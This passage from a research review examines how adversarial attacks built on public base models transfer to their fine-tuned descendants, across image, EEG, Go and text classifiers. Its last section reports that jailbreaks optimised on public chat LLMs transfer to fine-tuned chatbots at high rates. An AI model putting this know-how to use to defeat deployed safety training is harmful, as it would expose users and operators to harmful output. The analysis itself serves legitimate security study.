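| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 44% | 47% | 50% |

The researchers were surprised that attacks from surrogates were weaker on Flowers and Pets, the two specialised datasets, because these are much less varied than CIFAR-100. Their way of counting may explain some of the gap. The five backbones that had learned by restoring colours reached 88–90% on CIFAR-10 and 98–99% on CIFAR-100, about the error rate of random guessing, so these models may have been inaccurate before any attack. On Pets all five came within 0.2 points of 50%, which is odd for models with different architectures and training data. An organisation with a narrow task should not rely on the apparent protection in the table, especially since another attack,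 described below, did very well on Pets.

Arakelyan and colleagues also claim that having the base model's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about how the organisation trained the target. To test this, they trained two sets of models from one ResNet-50 backbone, changing only the batch size, the number of images per training step. They then used one set as surrogates to attack the other. On average, the backbone attack was at least as effective as attacks built on these near-copies, with only marginal differences on Flowers and Pets.

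The claim is broader than the experiment supports. Both sets started from the same public weights, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights effectively had them. The experiment compares two uses of the same base model. It shows that an attacker may gain nothing by training a close imitation of the target instead of attacking the base model's features. An attacker without the base model would presumably have done worse, but the researchers didn't test one.

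They also measured how far each attack shifted the target's output probabilities. The backbone attack shifted them more on average than a white-box attack did, so the researchers call it more disruptive. But a larger shift needn't mean more wrong answers, since a white-box attack only has to change the answer. The researchers also note that large changes in a model's uncertainty could make adversarial inputs easier to detect.

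### The ten-query comparison

According to the paper's abstract, attacks through the base model outperform strong black-box methods. The baseline was the Square attack, which queries the target while searching at random for image changes that raise its loss. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed it ten queries per image, to keep the number of queries equal across architectures and to imitate real-world limits.

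Ten queries are very few for a random search such as the Square attack. According to the same paper, black-box attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries per image, so the Square attack had at most 1% of the usual number. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that the base model's weights help an attacker more than ten queries do, which is useful to know when an organisation blocks repeated queries. If repeated queries are allowed, the Square attack might match or outperform the backbone attack, and a fair test would plot its success against the number of queries.

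### Perturbing the early layers

The backbone attack disturbs the base model's final features, which fine-tuning can change considerably. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, had already looked for a part of the network that changes less by measuring how far each layer's weights moved during fine-tuning. They found that the early layers moved least. In image models, these layers respond to edges and textures, which any new dataset will also contain.

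Their attack therefore acts on the first layer. It looks for a single perturbation that works on every image, so the attacker can compute it before the organisation has even begun fine-tuning. If $\phi_b^{(1)}$ is the output of the first layer, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left\|\phi_b^{(1)}(x+\delta)\right\|_F^2\right]$$

where the average runs over the images used for pre-training and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the layer's values. The backbone attack turns the features, whereas this one inflates them until the useful signals drown. A stronger version adds the second layer. The strongest also includes random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, because the target's data may differ from the pre-training data in both respects.

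Ban and Dong fine-tuned three base models on ten image datasets and allowed the attack to change each pixel by up to 0.05. Their success rate is the target's error rate on the whole test set, so it also includes mistakes the target would have made without the attack.

| Base model | Best earlier attack, average | Strongest early-layer attack, average | Range over the ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
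| ResNet-50 | 69% | 78% | 45–96% |
| ResNet-101 | 59% | 72% | 11–95% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 78% | 95% | 84–99% |

The reported rates come from the best of four versions of each perturbation, saved at different points during its optimisation. An attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know which version to pick, so the rates somewhat overstate what such an attacker could achieve with any of the attacks compared. The results also vary widely between base models. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the attack produced an 11% error on the target derived from ResNet-101 and a 95% error on the one derived from ResNet-50. On Pets, the dataset that looked fairly safe in the study of 352 models, the errors were 95%, 79% and 90% for the three base models.

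An attack that works well on the base model may work poorly on models fine-tuned from it. For ResNet-101, a standard universal perturbation had a success rate of 88% on the pre-training images but only 44% on average after fine-tuning. The basic early-layer attack rose from 37% to 67%. Someone who chose between the two by testing them on the base model would therefore pick the one that is less effective after fine-tuning.

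Ban and Dong attribute this to how consistent the attack's gradients are across images. The cosine similarity between the gradients for two different images was 0.61 for the early-layer attack and close to zero for the universal perturbation. They argue that directions that raise the loss on all images are more likely to carry over to new data. The idea is plausible, but their evidence comes mainly from their own attack. Among the seven other attacks they compared, higher consistency did not go with better transfer, and the attack with the lowest consistency came second overall.

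Longer fine-tuning did not weaken the attack in the cases that were tracked. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the fine-tuned model's accuracy under attack was 55% after five passes through the data. By the nineteenth pass it had dropped to 29%, while accuracy on clean images had improved by only 1.6 points. An organisation that chooses the version with the best clean accuracy could therefore end up with a more vulnerable model. These results count against the assumption that a model becomes safer the longer it is fine-tuned, though one or two datasets can't establish a general rule.

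### One encoder, four kinds of task

Both of these studies attacked classifiers. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a feature attack could also damage systems with different kinds of output. Their base model was CLIP, which is trained on captioned pictures and includes an image encoder that many other systems reuse. They attacked more than 20 of these systems, which outlined objects pixel by pixel (segmentation), located them with boxes (detection), wrote captions or answered questions about a picture.

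The attack splits the image into patches, as the encoder itself does, and turns the features of every patch away from their clean direction. If $f_l^p$ is the clean feature vector for patch $p$ at layer $l$ and $\tilde{f}_l^p$ is the altered one, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{p} \cos\left(f_l^p, \tilde{f}_l^p\right)$$

Treating each patch separately spreads the damage over the whole picture, which helps when the attacker doesn't know which part the target model uses. The budget was 8/255 per pixel. Hu and colleagues built the attack on two versions of CLIP's encoder, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L, and resized the images at random during the attack to help it transfer.

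The table gives some of the results. Each task has its own measure, and lower numbers mean more damage.

| Target, task and measure | Clean | Attack built on ViT-B/16 | Attack built on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation (overlap with correct regions) | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| ZSSeg, segmentation | 46.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| ZegFormer, segmentation | 41.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Detic, detection of familiar classes (average precision) | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
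| LLaVA, captioning (CIDEr, similarity to human captions) | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, question answering (accuracy) | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

Attacking the features worked far better than attacking the output of a related system. When Hu and colleagues used another segmentation model, DeOP, as the surrogate and maximised its ordinary training loss, SAN's score fell only to 35.0, although the two models share an encoder architecture and a task. The feature attack, which used neither labels nor a segmentation model, lowered the score to 6.1. Maximising SAN's own training loss with full access to SAN lowered it only to 7.1, so that white-box attack can't have been the strongest available. When a study reports that a transfer attack nearly matches a white-box attack, the comparison depends on how strong the white-box attack was.

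Performance fell least in question answering, where the two models tested kept about 67% of their clean accuracy under the strongest attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models often guess from the wording of the question and so depend less on the image. Detectors kept 29% of their clean performance on classes from their training data, but only 14% on new classes, for which they have to rely on what CLIP learned. Both results suggest that the more a target relies on the base model's features, the more a feature attack can damage it.

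### When a mismatched surrogate does more harm

The best surrogate sometimes has a different architecture from the target's encoder. For SAN, which uses a ViT-B encoder, the matching architecture was clearly best. But the attack built on ConvNeXt-L degraded ZSSeg and ZegFormer slightly more than the ViT-B attack did, although both models also use ViT-B encoders. The same was true of all five detectors that the study lists with a ViT-B/16 encoder. A defender who tests a model only against attacks built on the public model it appears to come from could therefore miss a stronger attack built on a related model.

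Hu and colleagues think that training on pictures and captions leads different architectures to rely on many of the same fragile features. Encoders with the same architecture but trained to classify images made much weaker surrogates, which supports this view. ConvNeXt-L's large size may also have helped.

A controlled study of deepfake detectors later supported the part about shared pre-training. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pre-training (on everyday objects or on faces) and five sets of training data. They compared pairs of detectors that matched in one of these respects with pairs that didn't, while holding the other two fixed. They measured success only on fake images that the target had caught before the attack, which avoids the denominator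 problem in the two classifier studies.

| What surrogate and target share | Gain in transfer rate, AutoAttack | Gain in transfer rate, margin attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Kind of pre-training | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data for the detection task | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |

AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks. The second attack searches for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. Architecture mattered most under AutoAttack, while pre-training mattered most under the second attack. The "closest" surrogate to a target therefore depends on the attack, which could also explain why the mismatched encoder sometimes worked better.

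Mamede and colleagues conclude, in line with Ban and Dong, that fine-tuning doesn't erase sensitivities acquired in pre-training. However, many of the matched pairs in Mamede's study had different architectures and can't have started from the same weights, so much of the effect must come from learning similar things from similar data, as the theory of non-robust features predicts. Mamede and colleagues also trained each configuration only once and attacked the detectors' outputs, so their study confirms the influence of pre-training but doesn't test feature attacks directly.

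### What a few labels add

The strongest limit on label-free attacks comes from EEG data, recordings of the brain's electrical activity made through electrodes on the scalp. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, studied private models built on public EEG encoders. These models detected seizures, recognised emotions or identified which movement a person was imagining. The attacker had the public encoder but could not query the private model.

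A label-free feature attack lowered the targets' balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) by only 5.9 points on average. Cong and colleagues then gave the attacker 20 labelled recordings per class from the same task, none of which the target had trained on. The attacker runs these through the encoder, rescales the features so that directions with a lot of variation within a class count for less, and averages each class into a *prototype* $p_c$. For a new recording with rescaled features $z(x)$, the score of class $c$ is $\cos(z(x), p_c)$, and the attacker raises the loss

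$$L(x, y) = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z(x), p_y))}{\sum_c \exp(\cos(z(x), p_c))}$$

The prototypes replace the output layer that the attacker can't see. They steer the perturbation towards features that separate the classes, so less of it goes into directions that have little effect on the target. With this loss, a single step of the fast gradient sign method lowered balanced accuracy by 22.9 points. The labelled recordings needn't come from the same source as the target's data. With examples from one person in a different imagined-movement dataset, the average drop across six targets was 16.7 points.

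This study also confirms that the training mode matters. The stronger attack lowered the scores of targets with only a new output layer by 31.8 points, and those of fully fine-tuned targets by 14.0. Full fine-tuning thus more than halved the damage, which qualifies Arakelyan and colleagues' finding that a feature attack works whatever the training mode.

The exception was MIRepNet, an encoder whose developers had pre-trained it specifically for imagined movement, the same kind of task as the target's. On that task, the label-free attack lowered the performance of MIRepNet's descendants by 27.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 for the descendants of three general-purpose encoders. When the attack used labels, the drops were 50.0 and 28.2 points. MIRepNet's fully fine-tuned descendants were no safer than those with a new output layer. Its different signal processing may account for some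 of the difference between encoders, but the result is also consistent with the geometry of their features. When most of an encoder's features matter for the target's task, almost any large displacement does harm. Many of a general-purpose encoder's features don't matter for that task, and a label-free attack uses much of its allowed perturbation to shift those.

Papers from 2026 often assume that attacks on a public encoder survive fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes a label-free attacker whose perturbations work on any downstream task. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) goes further and counts an attack as successful only if the target model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker intended. The evidence for attacks that work this broadly comes mostly from images. The EEG results suggest that for other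 data, defenders should also test against an attacker who has a few labelled examples, because a vulnerable model could look safe if tested only against the label-free attack.

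## Which changes to a model weaken transfer

An organisation can change its base model slightly, by rounding the weights to save memory, or replace almost everything in it. Transfer attacks generally weaken as the changes get larger, though not steadily, and a model that resists them is often just as easy to fool in other ways.

### Pruning and quantisation

Compression is the smallest change, since its purpose is to keep the original's answers. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested whether a compressed copy also keeps the original's weaknesses. They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removed between 10% and 50% of each network's filters, and retrained the network briefly after each cut. They then used seven attacks to build adversarial images on the originals and tested the pruned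 copies on the same images.

In most cases pruning made little difference. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.1% to 7.8%. Copies pruned with the most closely examined method scored between 7.1% and 8.3% on the same images, and removing half the filters gave no more protection than removing a tenth. There was an exception with another pruning method. A MobileNet with 10% of its filters removed scored 18.3% under attack, compared with 7.4% for the original, but with 20% removed it scored only 4.6%. If distance from the original were protecting the model, removing more filters should not have eliminated the gain.

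Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning doesn't undermine robustness, but they tested the pruned models only with attacks built on the originals. For PGD, attacking the pruned models directly could hardly have lowered accuracy further, because it was already down to 8%. Direct attacks could have made more difference with the Carlini and Wagner method, after which the pruned ResNet-50s still classified 60–73% of the images correctly. However, that attack was weak at the settings used, since it left the original at 68.3% accuracy even with full access to that model.

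Quantisation is less predictable because rounding turns smooth changes into steps. Suppose a layer can store only multiples of 0.1, so 0.26 becomes 0.3. If an attacker lowers the value to 0.255, it still rounds to 0.3. If the attacker lowers it to 0.24, it rounds to 0.2, so the stored value drops by 0.1, five times the actual change. This may explain an earlier finding, reported in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), that quantised models resist small perturbations better than their originals but large ones worse. The same paper cites evidence of gradient masking in networks with extremely coarse weights. A step function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is useless to an attacker. An attacker who uses the full-precision base model avoids this problem because its gradients are still usable.

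*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested perturbations that each work on many images. Pruning had little effect on how well they transferred, but perturbations built on quantised models had limited success against full-precision and pruned models. But on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, quantisation did not make any of the models more robust to white-box attacks.

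Other studies disagree about how much quantisation weakens transfer. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, describes an early experiment in which attacks transferred in both directions between compressed and uncompressed models, though how well they transferred depended heavily on the model, the compression method and the attack. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that images built on imitations of 8-bit models worked equally well on 8-bit hardware and on full-precision models. But it also says that its attack weakens on full-precision models, and presents this as proof that the attack exploits flaws specific to quantised hardware. These claims are hard to reconcile, so the paper doesn't settle the question.

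### Inputs that fool only the copy

Even a close copy has weaknesses of its own. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, quantised three image classifiers to 8-bit integers. Accuracy fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points, but on 6–8% of the images one model was right and the other wrong. Their attack, DIVA, looks for more such disagreements by maximising

$$p_o(y \mid x+\delta) - c\,p_t(y \mid x+\delta)$$

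where $p_o$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the correct answer, and $c$ is a weight, normally 1. In one example, the quantised copy labelled an altered photograph of a pineapple as a cairn, a pile of stones, with 79% confidence. The original still labelled it a pineapple.

The researchers compared DIVA with PGD built on the quantised copy, allowing each attack to change a pixel by at most 8/255. The percentages are shares of 3,000 images that the models classified correctly before the attack, and the ranges cover the three architectures.

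| Attack | Fools the copy | Fools the copy but not the original |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.4–98.7% | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA | 95.1–97.0% | 92.3–97% |

For ResNet-50, these results imply that about 59% of the PGD images that fooled the copy also fooled the original. DIVA avoided most of this transfer, and its success rate on the copy was only a few points lower. Hao and colleagues worried that operators who check a suspicious input by running it through the original would see nothing wrong. Similarly, someone who tests the copy only with images that fool the original will miss every input that fools only the copy.

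Even when two models are very similar, an attack can change the output of one and not the other. Suppose the gradients of two linear scores have an alignment of 0.95. An attacker can move at right angles to the first gradient, which leaves the first score unchanged but still has $\sqrt{1-0.95^2} = 31\%$ of the white-box effect on the second. At an alignment of 0.99, 14% remains. Either can be enough to fool the second model if the attacker's budget is many times the minimum that a white-box attack needs.

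This form of DIVA needs the weights of both models. When the attackers had only the quantised copy and trained a stand-in for the original, 71–96% of their images fooled the copy but not the original. When they had neither model's weights, 30–77% did.

Pruning changed these classifiers more than quantisation did. The pruned copies, some of which were also quantised, disagreed with the originals on 17–34% of clean images, and PGD images built on them transferred to the originals less often. But pruning alone did not make the copies any harder to attack directly, as white-box PGD still fooled them every time.

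### Related and independent pairs

Fine-tuning changes a model more, usually to fit new data. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) measured how much it helps an attacker when the surrogate and target are related by fine-tuning. They trained pairs of image classifiers in three ways: independently, by fine-tuning both from a third model, or by fine-tuning the target from the surrogate. In each case they made adversarial images on the surrogate with the one-step fast gradient sign method and tested them on the target.

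The clearest contrast came from handwritten digits. The surrogate had learned from MNIST, and the target from just 74 images in another collection, USPS. At a budget of 0.125, the transfer rates were as follows, as shares of the images that the target had classified correctly before the attack:

| How the two models are related | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Independently trained | Below 20% |
| Both fine-tuned from a third model | 29% |
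| Target fine-tuned from the surrogate | 82% |

Attacks therefore transferred much better from the target's own parent model than from a model that only shared an ancestor with it. The target had only 74 training images, so it may have kept nearly everything it inherited, and the 82% probably overstates the risk to a model fine-tuned on plenty of data.

The training data mattered too. Attacks on models that read MNIST digits transferred better from a source model trained on USPS, which is also handwritten, than from one trained on photographed house numbers. In one case a shared ancestor gave the attacker no advantage. The ancestor had trained on MNIST, the surrogate then trained on house numbers, and the target trained on synthetic digits on coloured backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST was too different from both later datasets. The surrogate also trained on 604,000 images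 after MNIST, so it may have kept little of what the ancestor had learned.

In the study, fine-tuning appeared to improve white-box robustness. In one comparison, a target trained from scratch kept 50.9% accuracy under white-box attack, while a fine-tuned one kept 85.0%. But the white-box attack was again the one-step method. On the USPS task at the largest budget, it did less damage to the fine-tuned model than images transferred from the source model did. An attacker with full access could have used those transferred images, so the white-box attack can't have found the worst inputs. The fine-tuned models also had smaller loss gradients, which the researchers read as a sign that the models were smoother and more robust. But very confident models also have small loss gradients, so a stronger attack might have erased part of the apparent gain.

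### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Since adapters leave the base model's weights frozen, one would expect them to preserve more of its weaknesses. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Downstream Transfer Attack* by specialising three public vision transformers on ten datasets, using full fine-tuning and two kinds of adapter, LoRA and AdaptFormer.

Unlike the earlier attacks, their feature attack chooses which layers to disturb for each image. It first attacks the base model's first layer and measures the average cosine similarity between the clean and altered features of each image patch. If the similarity is below 0.25, the attack stops. Otherwise it attacks all the layers from a third of the way up, picks the four whose features have changed direction the most, and starts again on those four. The attack could change each pixel by at most 10/255. The table gives the target models'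 average error rates over the full test sets, so these rates include mistakes the models would have made without an attack.

| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (trained on labelled images) | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DINO (trained to match views of the same image) | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
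| Average | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that adapters leave a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. But the averages differ by only about two points, and nearly all of that gap comes from two of the thirty combinations of base model and dataset. On SVHN, the attack produced an error rate of 37% on the fully fine-tuned DINO model, 78% with LoRA and 90% with AdaptFormer. On CIFAR-10, the rates for DINO were 75%, 90% and 91%. For AugReg, full fine-tuning left the model slightly more vulnerable than either adapter did.

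The gap may look small partly because the attack nearly always succeeds. With Ban and Dong's early-layer attack, which is weaker on these models, the average error was 51% after full fine-tuning, 63% with LoRA and 67% with AdaptFormer. LoRA models were also almost ten points more vulnerable when the base had gone through adversarial training. The conclusion therefore seems generally right, and it fits the 352-model study, in which surrogates from the same base worked far better against targets with only a new output layer than against fully fine-tuned ones. But full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee safety. On SVHN, models fully fine-tuned from AugReg and MAE had error rates of 90% and 84%.

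The main experiments compare transfer attacks with one another, not with a white-box attack on the targets. A white-box test would add little where a transfer attack already causes errors on 95% of images. It would be most useful for the fully fine-tuned DINO model on SVHN, whose 37% error could mean either that fine-tuning removed the weakness or that the attack disturbed features the model no longer used.

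### Chains of public text classifiers

These studies used models that researchers had specialised for the purpose. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, instead studied models that developers had published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They collected 45,688 text classifiers, traced which had been fine-tuned from which, and selected ten pairs for testing. In most pairs, the "upstream" model, from which the other was fine-tuned, was already a specialised classifier.

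The researchers attacked every model with six methods, which misspelled words, replaced them with synonyms or rephrased whole sentences. The texts came from four collections of reviews, 100 from each. On average, 78.57% of the altered texts that fooled the upstream model also fooled the downstream model. The paper's introduction gives 71.3% for what appears to be the same quantity, without explaining the difference.

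The 78.57% figure may not be a transfer rate in the usual sense. The researchers call an *original* text vulnerable if the attack on the upstream model succeeds, then ask whether it "still successfully attacks" the downstream model. They may have sent the same altered text to both models, or attacked the original text afresh on the second one. Their comparison figure suggests they attacked it afresh, since it gives the success rate against the downstream models on a standard dataset (58.24%) without selecting vulnerable texts first. If so, the finding is that related models tend to be weak on the same texts, and the useful number is the difference of about 20 points. An attacker who can't query the downstream model might do much worse than 78.57%.

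Unlike most of the other researchers, Qin and colleagues attacked both models in each pair directly. In the eight BERT pairs, the downstream models were easier to attack, by 16.8 points on average. In the two Electra pairs, they were harder to attack. The researchers suggest that Electra benefits from its pre-training, which teaches it to spot replaced words, as a defence would need to. That is plausible, but two pairs are too few to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the task, and one of the two downstream models was built to detect suicidal messages. Several other models in the study classified hate speech or Japanese text, and it is hard to say what counts as a wrong answer when such a model is given an English film review.

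### Go programs and changes of architecture

The largest change is to train a new model with a different architecture. The board game Go is a useful test because its best programs play far better than people but lose to a simple trick. Researchers had earlier trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger to it. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it.

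KataGo uses a convolutional network, which its developer had suggested might cause the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer. It learned only from games against itself, so it took no weights or game records from KataGo.

The old adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the new program, so the change of architecture almost stopped the attack from transferring. But the new program was still vulnerable. After the researchers trained the adversary further against it, the adversary won 78% of games with a variant of the same trick, even though the program now examined 65,536 positions per move instead of 512, which makes it a stronger player. The attacker could run the target's network but had no access to its weights or gradients, so an attacker with full access might have done even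 better.

The 2.5% isn't pure transfer either, because the adversary uses its opponent's network when choosing moves. Still, a player this weak should never beat a strong program, so even a few wins suggested that the flaw had survived. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is that both programs trained by self-play.

The same thing happened without a change of architecture when KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training. The updated program never lost to the old adversary, but the adversary won 92% of games after further training that used 8% as much computing power as the defence. A more thorough defence, with nine rounds of attack and retraining, gave partial protection. One new adversary beat the final version in 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. A different adversary still won 42% of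 games when KataGo examined 65,536.

An attack made for one image classifier can work on classifiers with other architectures without being retrained. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested adversarial patches, small areas of an image that an attacker replaces with a conspicuous pattern. A patch made for a ResNet-20 had a success rate of 84.2% on the deeper ResNet-56 and 78.8% on VGG-19, which has a different design. An attacker who can change a patch freely has much more power than one who must keep every pixel close to its original value, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the more constrained attacks transfer.

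### What predicts a fall in transfer

The share of weights that changed doesn't reliably predict how much transfer weakens. Quantisation shifts each weight only slightly, but in the study of universal perturbations it weakened transfer more than pruning did. Hao and colleagues found the opposite, with less transfer from pruned copies than from quantised ones. The two studies used different attacks and compressed their models differently, so the results needn't contradict each other. In Hao and colleagues' study, transfer was lower where the two models disagreed more often on ordinary images. An organisation whose specialised model keeps the base's labels could easily measure this disagreement, but DIVA shows that models can agree on over 90% of ordinary images and still have many weaknesses they don't share.

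There is better evidence that transfer weakens when the specialised model's training data differs more from the base model's, though most of it comes from digit datasets. Attacks transferred better between models trained on similar digit collections, and the exceptionally low error on SVHN came from a model first trained on everyday photographs and then adapted to house numbers. But two other base models adapted in the same way remained vulnerable, so the effect also depends on what the base model had learned and which of its layers the attack disturbed.

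The evidence on whether a more distant task weakens transfer is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues also attacked systems that outline or locate objects. The score for outlining fell from 48.1 to 15.5, while the score for locating fell only from 51.5 to 35.6. But they altered only part of each image in the locating test, so the difference may have nothing to do with the task. Hu and colleagues' results for CLIP suggest that it is more useful to ask how much the target still relies on the base model's features than whether its task is new.

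Whether changing the architecture weakens transfer depends on the attack, as Mamede and colleagues' comparison of deepfake detectors showed. In the Go experiments, an attack could fail after such a change because it no longer fit the target in detail, even though the underlying mistake remained.

None of these studies found a target that was both harder to attack through its base and robust to a strong direct attack. Several never ran a direct attack, and most changed the weights, data and task together. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one base model on one task, save copies during training, and run transfer and white-box attacks with the same budget on every copy. Ban and Dong's STL10 experiment did this with transfer attacks only.

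## Language models fine-tuned from a public model

Many organisations build chatbots by fine-tuning a public language model whose developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks built on the public model also work on its fine-tuned versions. It also tested direct attacks on the fine-tuned versions, which several earlier studies did not.

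The study used eight public chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, each with 7 to 13 billion weights. Each model was fine-tuned separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. This produced 40 targets, which were tested with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. The attacker had the base model's weights and knew that the target came from it, but could not query the target. All eight base models were released in 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

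Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. To check its judgments, two people read 50 answers that it had counted as successful attacks on one target. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 engaged with the request but were vague or incomplete, so a stricter count would lower that target's attack success rate by about a quarter.

### The transfer rate and its ceiling

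Tan and colleagues count a transfer only if the same prompt succeeds on both the base model and the target. For $N$ prompts, with $J = 1$ when the judge finds the answer harmful and $J = 0$ otherwise, the transfer rate is

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(f_b(x_i))\; J(f_t(x_i))$$

The transfer rate's denominator includes prompts that failed on the base model, so the rate can't exceed the attack's success rate on the base. If 34 of 100 prompts work on the base and 12 of those also work on the target, the transfer rate is 12%, even though about a third of the working prompts transferred. Prompts that fail on the base but would have worked on the target don't count as transfers.

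With full access to fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, one standard attack succeeded on 34.8% of the requests. When the researchers ran the same attack on the base model and transferred the prompts to the fine-tuned versions, it succeeded on 12.4%. This drop doesn't show that fine-tuning removed nearly two-thirds of the risk, because another attack on the base model, which selected prompts for their ability to transfer, reached 75.8% on the same targets.

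The table gives the rates for all eight families. Those for fine-tuned models are averages over the five versions.

| Base model | Standard attack on the base | Standard attack on fine-tuned models | Standard attack, transferred from the base | Selected attack on the base | Selected attack, transferred from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 47.4% | 24.4% | 87% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 29.6% | 9.4% | 82% | 62.6% |
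| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 34.8% | 12.4% | 96% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43% | 43.8% | 17.2% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 48.4% | 17.8% | 92% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 65.0% | 24.4% | 100% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 70.2% | 39.6% | 99% | 85.6% |
| Average | 48.0% | 49.8% | 21.9% | 94.5% | 75.9% |

The standard attack worked on Llama-3-8B itself only 34% of the time, which capped its transfer rate at 34%. The selected attack succeeded 2.8 times as often on the base model, and its successes were 2.2 times as likely to survive fine-tuning (79% against 36%). Together, these differences account for its roughly sixfold higher transfer rate (75.8% against 12.4%).

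Fine-tuning also did not protect the models from direct attack. On average, the standard attack succeeded on 48.0% of requests to the base models and 49.8% of requests to the fine-tuned ones. A second white-box method succeeded on 59.5% and 60.3%, respectively. The success rate therefore dropped to 21.9% under transfer because the prompts fitted the base models too closely, not because the fine-tuned models were much harder to attack.

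An attacker with full access could also use the prompts selected for transfer, and so could succeed more often than the white-box rates indicate. The second white-box method succeeded more often than the selected attack in four of the eight families, reaching 100% on the DeepSeek models. Results also depend on the requests used. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the standard white-box attack on the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B models succeeded 70.0% of the time, about twice its rate on AdvBench and slightly more than the selected attack's 67.0%.

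The selected attack behind the 75.8% took more work than the attack behind the 12.4%, because it learned from other fine-tuned versions of the same base. It needed only a few of them. Against one version of Llama-2-7B, its transfer rate was 59% with one such model, 65% with two and 67% with three. These models didn't need to resemble the target either. Against a version trained on programming, the rate was 76% when none of the other models was trained on programming and 72% when one was.

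### Predicting transfer from the base model

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the base model's internal values can be used to predict which jailbreaks will transfer. They recorded these values at each layer for each prompt and trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. They trained it on results from some fine-tuned versions and tested its predictions on a different version.

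For Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose with depth until roughly the fifteenth layer, then levelled off at about 75% or slightly higher. It stayed at that level when the unseen version had been fine-tuned on mathematics and the others had not. The other base models showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning leaves most of the base model's internal structure in place, so whatever makes a jailbreak transfer can already be detected in the base model.

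The probe's 75% accuracy is hard to judge because the paper leaves some details unclear. Guessing would give 50% if the test set contained equal numbers of transferring and non-transferring prompts, as it did in a related test. A prompt counts as transferring only if it succeeds on both models. Unless the researchers first removed prompts that failed on the base model, some of the probe's accuracy could come from detecting prompts that worked on neither model.

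The emphasis on deeper layers differs from the results for images. Ban and Dong's image attack exploited early layers because fine-tuning changed them least, but Tan and colleagues found no clearly stable layers in Llama-2-7B. When they adapted the attack to text, its transfer rates were only 2–11%. The adapted attack also succeeded on 6–23% of requests to the base models, so the low transfer rates may only mean that the adaptation was weak.

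### Adapters, further alignment training and quantisation

All 40 targets had gone through full fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues also tried other ways of preparing the versions trained on Alpaca, one of the general instruction datasets. One was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), further alignment training that rewards answers people are likely to prefer. The table shows how often the selected attack transferred.

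| How the researchers prepared the target | Average transfer rate | Range over eight base models |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.1% | 62–83% |
| LoRA adapter | 77.0% | 66–85% |
| Fine-tuning followed by RLHF | 66.9% | 54–76% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 76.3% | 62–86% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 73.5% | 57–82% |

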